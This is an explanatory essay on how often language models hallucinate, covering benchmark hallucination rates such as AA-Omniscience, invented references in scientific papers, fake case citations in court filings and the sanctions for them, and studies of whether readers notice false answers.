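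Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses L points, A scores 57 − 37L and B scores 50 − 3L. A scores higher only when L is below about 0.2, so B is the better choice unless wrong answers do very little harm.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 resembles Model A. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, listed it as correct on 57% of the questions in its AA-Omniscience test. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* also reports a hallucination rate of 86% and a ratio of 1.51 false answers for every correct one. That ratio is 86 divided by 57, but the two percentages have different denominators. The 86% applies only to the 43 questions in 100 that GPT-5.5 did not get right, so the model gave about 37 wrong answers for every 57 correct ones,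 a ratio of 0.65.

### Short factual questions

Short questions with a single answer, like those in the SimpleQA test that Kalai and colleagues used in their experiments, are the easiest to score. Of the SimpleQA questions GPT-5 did not answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to about 86%, or about 24% with the consistency check.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed a harder test for Artificial Analysis. Its first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. A program wrote them from authoritative publications and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton. The right answer is 24.8, and a grading model marks "25" as partly correct. Models have no access to search, and the prompt tells them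 to answer only if they are confident. The hallucination rate is the measure in the third row above:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + declined)

The test also has a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A program that declined every question would score 0, and in November 2025 it would have come fourth among the 36 models tested.

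The net score deducts one point for each wrong answer, so guessing raises the score on average whenever the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues prefer this to plain accuracy, but they do not think 50% is the right threshold for every situation. The prompt also doesn't specify the penalty, so models may differ in what they treat as "confident".

### Scores since November 2025

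The last column of this table is calculated from the published figures, which are rounded.

| Model | Date of score | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | November 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49 |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | 64% | 39 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 (extra high effort) | April 2026 | 57% | 86% | 37 |
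| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | December 2026 | 79% | about 57% | 12 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) | December 2026 | at least 45% | 4% | about 2 at most |

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, even the best models were right only slightly more often than wrong. A year later, the highest accuracy had doubled. The improvement is probably larger than it looks, because the current 3,000-question version leaves out questions that most models had come to answer correctly.

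Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first in both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so Fable answered about 12% of the questions wrong. That is about 57% of the questions it did not get right, though rounding could put the true figure anywhere from 51% to 63%. Fable therefore still answers more than half of the questions it would do better to decline, but there are far fewer such questions than there were for GPT-5.

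Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate of any leading model. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) describes it as hallucinating "at 4.2% on factual questions". Artificial Analysis's page gives 4% for Carbon at medium effort, which confirms the figure to the nearest percentage point. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions Carbon did not answer correctly, though Voss's wording suggests a share of all questions. Since Carbon answered at least 45% of all questions correctly, its wrong answers made up at most 2.3% of the total. It declined or only partly answered nearly all the other questions it did not get right.

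The effort setting also matters. Franzen's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (2026) reported at Carbon's launch in October that the model had a higher hallucination rate than Gemini 4 Argon, Google's previous flagship. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives results for high effort, so both reports may be right.

The hallucination rates of Google's models changed more than most. In December 2025, TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a rate of 91% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rate of 50% in April 2026, and Gemini 4 Argon now has a rate of 4%. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) attributes part of the model's gain in Artificial Analysis' overall ranking to fewer hallucinations.

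That ranking may have encouraged developers to reduce false answers. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the overall score, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. Of these 15 points, model A from the first table would earn 6.4 and model B 9.7. A program that always declined to answer would earn 5, slightly less than A.

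A model can have a low hallucination rate even if it answers few questions correctly, so the rate means very little without an accuracy figure. In June 2026 the model with the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list was MiniCPM5-1B, at 1%. As its name suggests, it has only about a billion parameters, so it probably got its low rate by declining most questions.

### Whether reasoning helps

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users can often choose how much effort the model spends on these steps. Extra effort makes little difference for obscure facts. Claude Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 77% at high effort, 78% at extra high and 79% at maximum, with net scores of 64, 65 and 67. About 12 or 13 answers in 100 are wrong at every setting. Carbon may even do worse with more effort, since its high setting does not have one of the three lowest rates on the list,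 the third of which is 8%.

This is roughly what we would expect if the errors come from missing facts. Writing out steps can help a model count letters, but it can't supply a birthday the model never learned. Reasoning could still reduce errors by helping a model notice that it is unsure, if its developers have trained it to decline to answer in that case. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini are both reasoning models, yet their error rates on SimpleQA were far apart. For these questions, whether a model reasons seems to matter less than how readily it declines to answer.

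### Summaries and long answers

Tests of faithfulness give the model a document and check whether its output adds to or contradicts that document. Vectara, a company that sells AI search tools, ranks models by how often their summaries contain such errors, using another model to check them. Voss reports Vectara's July 2026 rates as 7% for GPT-5.4, 5% for a Mistral model and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.4's rate is about twice that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it is the newer and more capable model. Knowing more facts does not necessarily help with this task, and may even lead a model to add true details that the document lacks, which the test counts as errors.

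A long answer contains many statements, so testers often split it into single claims and check each one. The result then depends on whether they report errors per claim or per answer. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, a report with 50 claims has a 64% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). To get that chance below 5%, the error rate per claim would have to fall to about 0.1%. Scoring by claim also favors vague answers, because they contain fewer statements that a checker could find false.

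Some newer tests use the stricter measure. In one, Artificial Analysis gives models 120 legal tasks written by Harvey, a maker of AI software for lawyers, and checks the finished documents against the source files. A document with even one material hallucination gets no credit. This is closer to the standard a court or client would demand. But a single bad sentence per document can produce a low score, so the score is a poor guide to how much of the text is wrong.

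### Guesses and stable errors

Two wrong answers can count the same in a test score even if one would change when the question is asked again and the other would not. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) give the example of a multiple-choice question about treating a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. When they shuffled the options, Llama3-8B chose different drugs, while Llama3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline every time, although that drug has known risks in pregnancy. A user who asked twice might notice that the first model seemed to be guessing, but repeating the question would not reveal the second model's error.

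Ganesh and colleagues tested 16 open models on eight sets of questions, varying the order of the options, the order of the worked examples in the prompt, or the wording. For each question, they calculated self-consistency, the chance that two randomly chosen versions of the prompt lead to the same answer. They called an answer stable if this was at least 0.8, which for ten versions means that at least nine lead to the same answer.

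Changing the prompts barely affected overall accuracy, which is why earlier researchers had seen little to worry about. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama2-13B-Chat had an accuracy of about 35% with every version of the prompt, but its answer changed at least once on about 60% of the questions. Llama3-8B-Instruct was about as accurate, but its answer changed on only 31%. Some correct answers also changed with the prompt, so the share of questions that models reliably got right was smaller than their accuracy.

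The kind of error depended on the questions. Most errors on TruthfulQA, a collection of popular misconceptions, were stable, as we would expect if the models had learned a misleading pattern. Many more were unstable on Med-HALT, which is consistent with models guessing when they have no pattern to follow. Comparing several answers can expose a guess, but correcting a stable error requires better training data or an outside source.

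The study also suggests that common detection methods detect instability rather than falsehood. Ganesh and colleagues tested four methods on three sets of questions. The average scores for stable and unstable answers differed by a statistically significant amount in 11 of the 12 cases, while those for right and wrong answers did so in only 6. Their summary, that these methods detect "consistency, not correctness", is therefore a little too strong, but semantic entropy also has the weakness they describe.

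Shuffling four options is a weak test of stability, because an error that persists when the options are reordered may still disappear when the question is reworded, as many did in Kim and colleagues' test with open questions. The multiple-choice format also prevents models from declining to answer, so they sometimes guess when they would otherwise have abstained. All 16 models are also several years old.

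### How much retrieval helps

Retrieval means giving the model documents or search results to answer from. It should help most when the model lacks a fact, because the retrieved text can supply it. Ganesh and colleagues added a Wikipedia search to their models for two sets of questions, and many answers that had been wrong or unstable became reliably correct.

For many of the remaining errors, a model that had always given the same wrong answer to a question now gave different answers depending on the wording. The search caused at least a large part of this. It matched words rather than meanings, so a paraphrase could bring up a different article, and this happened most on the questions with unstable answers. A better search engine might reduce the problem. However, the experiment was easier because the researchers had chosen questions that came from Wikipedia, so the right source was always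 available to the search.

A model can find the right document and still summarize it incorrectly. Vectara's rates of 3–7% come from summaries of a text given to the model, so even a perfect search would not eliminate these errors. A model can also cite a real source for a claim that the source does not support, which makes a link weaker evidence than it appears to be. Voss cites an October 2026 study by the marketing firm First Page Sage, in which the three lowest-ranked chatbots got their citations wrong more often than their answers. If the source itself is wrong, as with the glue on the pizza, an answer that follows it faithfully will also be wrong.

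Retrieval also depends on the knowledge a model already has. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model must understand an acronym before it can search for it efficiently, and that an overconfident model may not search at all. They suggest that a model such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate, may work well with search tools because it is better at recognizing when it needs them.

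### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test that Google published in November, consists of 544 questions that nearly everyone can answer. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

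The five best of 18 models got 96–98% of the questions right on a single attempt. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right every time, across repeated attempts and the variants in a group, the average for these five fell to 85.8%. The best of them reached 92.4%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra. All five models succeeded on at least one attempt per group, so they were able to answer but did not do so consistently. This matters for anyone who automates a task, because a process that needs four right answers in a row, each with a 97% chance, will fail more than one time in ten.

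Questions about pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all the models, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses. A wrong count of mugs is a hallucination in the sense used here, because the picture does not support it. The phrase "perceiving patterns that do not exist" is least metaphorical in this case, since the model does take in an image. But a model may miscount by overlooking a mug or by inventing one.

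Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four attempts, and on which a failure would look absurd. A random sample of easy questions would produce far fewer failures, so these percentages are not error rates for easy questions in general. The results do show that such failures still happen and how unevenly they occur.

### Graders, leaks and ordinary use

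Models grade most of these tests, and grading mistakes matter more as error rates fall. Carbon answered at least 1,350 of the 3,000 questions in the current AA-Omniscience correctly, so its 4.2% rate is a share of at most 1,650 questions, or about 69 answers. If the grader had misjudged 20 of those answers, the rate would be off by more than a percentage point. That would hardly matter for GPT-5's 81%, but it is about a quarter of Carbon's rate.

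Jackson and colleagues originally chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human graders more often than three alternatives did. Using it to grade Google's own models carries some risk of favoritism, though comparing a short answer with a reference leaves less room for this than judging an essay does. For some longer tasks, Artificial Analysis uses judges from three companies to reduce this bias. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its graders in August, scores rose slightly on the affected tests, but the ranking of models stayed largely the same. Small score differences between models or between months may therefore be due to the grader.

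Widespread cheating or accidental leakage of questions is unlikely on this test. If models had learned the published questions during training, they should do better on those than on the ones Artificial Analysis keeps private. Across 86 models in October 2026, the average net score was 0.2 points higher on the private questions. This check cannot rule out that one developer trained on the published set.

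The differences between the test and ordinary use are harder to correct for. Most people do not ask chatbots questions as specialized as the heating value of coal coke, so they should see fewer errors than AA-Omniscience suggests. But they also seldom tell the chatbot to answer only when it is confident, which could raise the error rate, since GPT-5-mini's errors depended heavily on such instructions. Many chatbots now search the web, which the test forbids, and audits of their answers about the news come closer to how people use them. A developer can measure the error rate on its own users' questions, but outsiders who have only the public scores can tell which models guess less, not how often a model will mislead a particular person.

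## False references in science, courts and official reports

Anyone can check whether a cited article or court decision exists, so references give a better idea than test scores of how much false output people publish or file in court. Models often invent references, probably because they store titles imprecisely, and the invented references end up in documents that stay public for years.

### Invented references in scientific papers

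In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers to find out how many false references reach the scientific literature. The papers came from PubMed Central, a collection of journal articles, and from three archives of preprints, which are papers that authors post without waiting for peer review.

Their software searched two large indexes of scholarly works for the title of each reference and matched 95.1% of the references. GPT-4o-mini then removed references to non-academic sources and repaired titles the software had copied badly, which left 1.54% unmatched. The researchers looked up the rest on Google Scholar.

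An unmatched title may still be real. Long before chatbots existed, some titles failed to match because of formatting errors or because no index listed the work. The share of unmatched titles was fairly stable until late 2022, then rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues treat the earlier share as the baseline and the excess over it as a sign of hallucination. The table gives this excess for August 2025.

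| Collection | References checked | Excess unmatched | Estimated invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mathematics, physics, computer science) | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (journal articles) | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932 invented references, assuming the trends up to August continued until December. Journal articles account for nearly two thirds of the August total because there are so many of them, although their rate is low. The researchers checked only a 10% sample of these articles, so they presumably scaled up the count from that sample. The average arXiv paper in the study has about 30 references, so arXiv's rate of 0.39% means about one invented reference for every eight or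 nine papers.

The method estimates how many references are invented but can't identify which ones. Suppose that 1% of titles went unmatched before chatbots and 1.4% do now. Of 14 unmatched titles in 1,000 references, about 10 would be ordinary matching failures and 4 would be inventions. If an editor made an accusation of invention over each of the 14, about 10 of those accusations would be wrong.

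The estimate also assumes that only chatbots raised the share of unmatched titles. Good evidence links the excess to AI, since it was larger in arXiv subfields where more abstracts showed signs of AI-assisted writing (r = 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers. The timing fits less well, because the steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release and well after researchers had started using it to write. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects the arrival of AI search and research assistants that add citations automatically. This explanation doesn't quite fit either, because search should give a model real titles to copy.

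The true number is probably higher than the estimate. The method checks only titles, so a real title with the wrong authors passes. It also accepts a title if Google Scholar shows that several papers cite it, so an invented title can pass once enough authors have copied it. The method also cannot detect when a real paper is cited for a claim it does not support, an error that Zhao and colleagues believe is more common.

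### Who cites them and who gets the credit

The invented references are spread thinly over many papers rather than concentrated in a few entirely machine-written ones. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to 10%) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Many authors seem to accept a few suggestions from a chatbot without checking them and add them to an otherwise sound list.

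Papers with invented references tend to have less experienced authors. On arXiv, their last authors had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. The gap was 73% on SSRN and 27% in PubMed Central. Invented references were also more common in papers by one author or a small team, perhaps because fewer people read the reference list before submission.

The names in invented references are less likely than those in real ones to belong to a known researcher. When they do, the researcher is usually prominent, averaging 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those named in comparable real references. Niimi found an example of this error in GPT-4.1's references. Famous names often appear near a topic in the training data, a misleading pattern that makes them a likely guess for the author of any paper on it. Male names are also 6.4 percentage points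 more common in invented references, though Zhao and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

The real references in these papers also lean towards prominent researchers. If chatbots suggested them, chatbots are affecting who gets credit much more than they would through invented references alone. But newcomers to a field may cite its best-known researchers without help from AI, and the comparison papers matched these papers in field, date and number of references, but not in the authors' experience.

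### Moderation, peer review and Google Scholar

arXiv moderators do not systematically check reference lists, but they reject many papers with invented references, probably because such papers have other faults. In 30,981 rejected manuscripts, the rate of invented references reached 2.2% by August 2025, several times the rate in accepted papers. But arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects, so an estimated 78.8% of the invented references still appeared in accepted papers.

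Peer review removed few of the remaining invented references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. This figure excludes papers never published in a journal, including any that editors rejected because of their references. Rates were markedly higher in the least influential tenth of journals and lower in the most influential tenth, with no clear trend in between.

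Google Scholar also creates entries for works that it finds only in other papers' reference lists, and a growing number of these works do not exist. Someone who looks up an invented title may find it listed and conclude that the work is real. Developers train models on the same open archives, so future models may learn some of these titles as facts.

### Ten models asked for references

Published papers contain only the references that authors chose to keep. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, examined the references models produce before anyone selects among them. He had ten models without search access answer prompts on about a hundred topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, then checked the resulting 69,557 references against three databases. The share that failed the check ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

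These rates overstate how much the models invented. Naser's software scored each reference from 0 to 100 by comparing its title, authors and year with the closest real record, and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated. More than half of the failures scored between 65 and 79, and probably described real papers with some details wrong. Only 6% resembled no known publication. If the near matches count as real, the ten models' hallucination rates fall to 9–24%. So most of these errors were distorted versions of real references, as we would expect if models represent titles and authors poorly.

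Claude Haiku 4.5 came last here, although it had one of the lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience in 2025. The prompts may explain the difference, because Naser told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed but also to list at least eight. Haiku gave almost twice as many references as GPT-5-mini, which may have followed the first instruction more closely than the second.

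About 50% of the references in structural engineering failed the check, compared with 27% in AI, a field whose papers are mostly free online. Every model also did worse when Naser asked for recent papers than when he asked for influential older ones.

Naser also reports that no model offered formal citations unasked in 3,030 responses, and concludes that requests for citations cause models to invent them. The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because the prompts in that part of the study told the models not to cite any papers or authors. The result shows that models can follow such an instruction, but the study didn't test what they would do without it.

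More usefully, titles were more likely to be real when more than one model gave them. Of the titles that only one model gave, 16.5% matched a real publication, compared with 87.4% of those that two models gave and 95.6% of those that three or more gave, though a later passage in the paper gives 91.8% for three. Similarly, when a single model was asked three times, 28.6% of the titles that appeared once were real, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice. Semantic entropy works for the same reason, since a model tends to repeat what it remembers and vary what it guesses.

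The rise from 16.5% to 95.6% makes the method look better than it is. The lower figure covers only titles that no other model confirmed, whereas about 58% of all references passed the check. Some prompts also gave the models a list of real papers to choose from, which would make agreement easier if Naser included those answers in the comparison. Models agree mostly on famous works, so a researcher who kept only the shared titles would lose many real but obscure papers. Looking up each title is simpler and more reliable than comparing the models' answers.

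### From *Mata v. Avianca* to 2,334 decisions

In 2023, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a brief opposing the dismissal of their client's injury claim against the airline Avianca, because their firm's research subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions. The brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that they had acted in bad faith. He imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm, and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

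Castel attached one of the fake opinions to his ruling as an example. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main US legal databases, at first imported the fake opinion's text, with links to other invented cases. Within days both companies had replaced the text with an image. They now put warnings on decisions that discuss such citations. Three years later, only one other court had cited the fake opinion, to describe the danger of invented cases. Attentive database editors can apparently keep an invented source from spreading, while similar entries accumulate on Google Scholar.

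The standard count of these cases is Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database he started in April 2025 while teaching law in Paris. It lists decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. Many contain only a warning. The database listed 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

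Other collections are smaller. In early June 2026, Charlotin had listed 1,058 US cases, while Lexis had put its warning on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797.

In October, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US decisions in the database. People representing themselves were responsible in 885 of these and lawyers in 587. The lawyers' cases numbered 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) attributes 64% of his 100 entries to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers or their firms. His list includes suspected as well as confirmed cases.

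Many people who represent themselves cannot afford a lawyer, and Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, who analyzed Charlotin's database, calls it "a scandal" that free or cheap AI tools have failed so many of them (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2025). But professionals with far more resources make the same mistake. A senior English prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court, according to a *Guardian* report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). The newspaper understood that the citation came from an AI response to an internet search, so a lawyer can encounter a hallucination without choosing to use a chatbot.

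### Whether the number is falling

The number of decisions per quarter in 2026 fell from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools, and told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

Part of the decline may disappear as he finds more decisions. The 690 entries in the database in mid-December 2025 and the 1,390 in the four quarterly totals account for all but about 250 of the 2,334 entries. Most of those 250 are probably older decisions that he added late. A similar number of late additions for the third quarter would more than cancel its decline. Judges also rule weeks or months after a brief is filed, so a fall in decisions would reflect earlier changes in what people file.

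The errors may also be getting harder to notice. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sanctioned a lawyer whose brief contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations, nearly all involving real cases. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that the problem now often takes this form, which is harder to recognize than a nonexistent case. She also called the problem "worse—not better", though the later quarterly totals cast some doubt on that.

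In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Nadia Hicks (2026) explains which checks work for which errors. A free lookup tool finds nonexistent cases, and commercial services flag decisions that later courts have overturned. If a brief cites a real case for a point the case does not support, someone has to read the case to find the error. Hicks cites recent tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or conceded points their client did not need to give up.

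False output in court filings can include testimony as well as case law. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal. No citation tool would find such an error, because catching it requires comparing the brief with the trial record.

Lawyers who switch from general chatbots to legal products can still get false references. Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that chatbots were the most common source of hallucinations in filings. Among the US lawyers' cases that Vaquill counted, only 117 decisions named a tool. About 57 of these involved ChatGPT or another GPT model, but 30 to 40 involved products made for lawyers. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates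 of 17–33% in legal research systems that use retrieval.

### Sanctions and filing rules

As of October, the largest penalty against US lawyers in the database came from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over a winery. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) notes that the federal court in Oregon sanctioned the client as well as the attorneys. The briefs cited 15 nonexistent cases, and the judge permanently dismissed the claims. According to Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction*, the $110,204 total consisted of a $15,500 fine and $94,704 towards the opponents' legal fees. ABA Journal reports that the judge called the case "a notorious outlier".

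Other large sums also come from fees, because opponents have realized they can ask for payment for the time they spend on false citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that an Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 on these grounds. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an award of more than $85,000 in Florida. The Sixth Circuit issued the steepest sanction of any federal appeals court, a $30,000 fine, according to ComplexDiscovery.

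Such amounts are unusual. Only 158 of the 587 cases involving US lawyers involved a payment, and the median payment was $3,000. Courts recorded a professional sanction in 116 cases. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months.

Judges often care as much about how lawyers respond after someone finds an error as about the error itself. The Fifth Circuit ordered the lawyer in *Fletcher* to pay $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. In *Couvrette*, the lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that had rested on them, which the court called a cover-up. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, who learned that the quotations in his brief did not exist and responded by removing the quotation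 marks.

Some courts have responded with new rules. In late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The Fifth Circuit had considered a broader rule, under which anyone filing a document would have had to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. After receiving 13 public comments, the court decided against it because existing rules already require accurate filings. The Ninth Circuit imposed a certification requirement on a single firm for two years.

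The Fifth Circuit's reasoning is sound for lawyers, who have always been responsible for what they sign. A line on a form may be more useful to people without a lawyer, who may not know that a chatbot can invent a case. Nobody seems to have compared courts with and without such rules to see whether the rules reduce false citations.

### Reports for governments and clients

False references have also appeared in documents that governments and companies rely on. In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to give the Australian government a partial refund for a $440,000 report. According to a news story that Willison quotes, the report contained several errors, and Deloitte admitted using generative AI to help produce it.

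In June 2026 another large consulting firm, KPMG, had a similar problem with a report on AI, which contained many hallucinations according to *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of…* (Hale, 2026). Hale also reports a warning from GPTZero that invented citations are becoming more common. GPTZero has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells software that detects AI-written text, but anyone can check whether a cited source exists.

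The clearest government example is a prominent US report on children's health. Zhao and colleagues list it among documents containing hallucinated content, citing a *Science* news article about its fake citations, which Trump administration officials played down. A reference to a nonexistent study strongly suggests that AI was used but doesn't prove it, since people can invent references too. The Deloitte case is more certain because the firm admitted using AI.

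Three examples are too few to show how common the problem is in such reports. Zhao and colleagues expect it to be worse there than in science, because there is no index for checking the claims in a policy memo. Their argument is reasonable, but they did not measure the problem. Courts have an advantage because the opposing side usually wants to find mistakes. But this check can fail, as it did in a 2026 case where the lawyers on both sides had used AI (Amir, 2026, *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*).

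### Why these counts are not error rates

The court database contains only cases in which someone noticed a false citation and a judge wrote about it. Charlotin told NPR that he suspected there were many more, as MPR News (2025) reports. Nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI, so the total of 2,334 can't be converted into an error rate. Nor does the large share of people without lawyers show that they make more errors per filing than lawyers do. The total can rise because models invent more citations, more people use AI, opponents check filings more carefully or judges mention the problem more often.

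Zhao and colleagues do have a denominator, since they checked every reference they could extract. But their rate describes published references, not the output of models. It can be written as a product:

r = u × h × m

Here u is the share of references that authors take from a model, h is the share of those that the model invented, and m is the share of invented references that the authors miss. If authors take 5% of their references from a model that invents one in five, and miss 39% of the invented ones, then r is 0.39%, the rate on arXiv. The result would be the same if they took 2% from a model that invents half. We can't tell these cases apart from the published rate alone. The rate can also rise while models improve if authors rely on them more, which may have happened up to August 2025.

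By the same formula, halving the number of inventions that authors miss reduces the published rate exactly as much as halving the number that models produce. When the Fifth Circuit asked the lawyer in *Fletcher* how she had verified her citations, she described no steps, and the court concluded that she had taken none. A hallucinated case in a brief therefore has at least two causes, the model's invention and the lawyer's failure to catch it, and a better model removes only the first. Discovering that a case does not exist takes a minute, but establishing that a real one does not support the argument takes perhaps an hour.

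To measure how often court filings contain false references, someone would have to draw briefs at random and check every citation, including those that no opponent questioned. Checking that the cited cases exist is now fairly easy, because Free Law Project, the nonprofit where Hicks works, offers software that compares all the citations in a document with more than 18 million in its database. Lawyers would still have to do a great deal of reading to check whether the real cases support the arguments.

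## Whether readers notice false answers

Researchers have tested whether people believe false answers by giving them true and false answers and recording which ones they trust, check or act on. On average, readers rate false answers as less accurate than true ones, but they still follow many of the false ones.

### Chatty and warm chatbots

In an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, participants found false health information more credible when a chatbot was more conversational. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes the experiment, in which 477 people believed they were helping to test a health assistant. Each participant sent it one question and got a wrong answer, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

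The evidence for an effect of warmth is weaker. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions along with a chatbot's answers, three right and three wrong. About half the participants got a neutral chatbot, and the rest got one that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant agreed with it were about twice as high for the warm version. But participants with the warm chatbot did not get significantly fewer of those questions right. Some people persuaded by the warm tone might have been wrong anyway, because someone who rejects the chatbot's wrong answer can still pick another wrong option.

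### False answers rated above refusals

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 599 US adults to rate 18 answers each, on topics such as health, law and finance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written true and false answers to the same questions. Each participant saw one response per question, and some participants occasionally saw a refusal instead of an answer. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the true answers 0.8 points more accurate than the false ones. The average rating was 3.5, so true answers scored about 3.9 and false ones about 3.1. Readers noticed a difference, but they rated the typical false answer slightly above the middle of the scale.

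The gap was smaller among people with a strong dislike of uncertainty (0.72 points) than among those with a weak one (0.93).

Participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, by roughly one and a half points. When the chatbot refused only two of the 18 questions, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When it refused four, the increase could have been due to chance. Refusing some questions did not lead participants to rate the chatbot's other answers as more accurate than those of a chatbot that never refused.

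This matters for post-training because developers use people's ratings to decide which answers to reward. If raters prefer a doubtful answer to "I don't know", they encourage guessing, much as accuracy tests do. Nahar and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings they collected, so they have not shown how strong this effect would be. Their participants also rated the chatbot as a whole about equally well whether or not it refused. Developers who ask people to rate the whole conversation might therefore encourage guessing less than those who ask about each answer.

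### How often people follow wrong advice

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether people act on a chatbot's answers even when they are wrong. In three experiments, 1,372 people worked on puzzles that have a tempting but wrong answer, and could consult a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. In the first experiment, people who opened the chat followed correct advice more than 90% of the time and incorrect advice about 80% of the time, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

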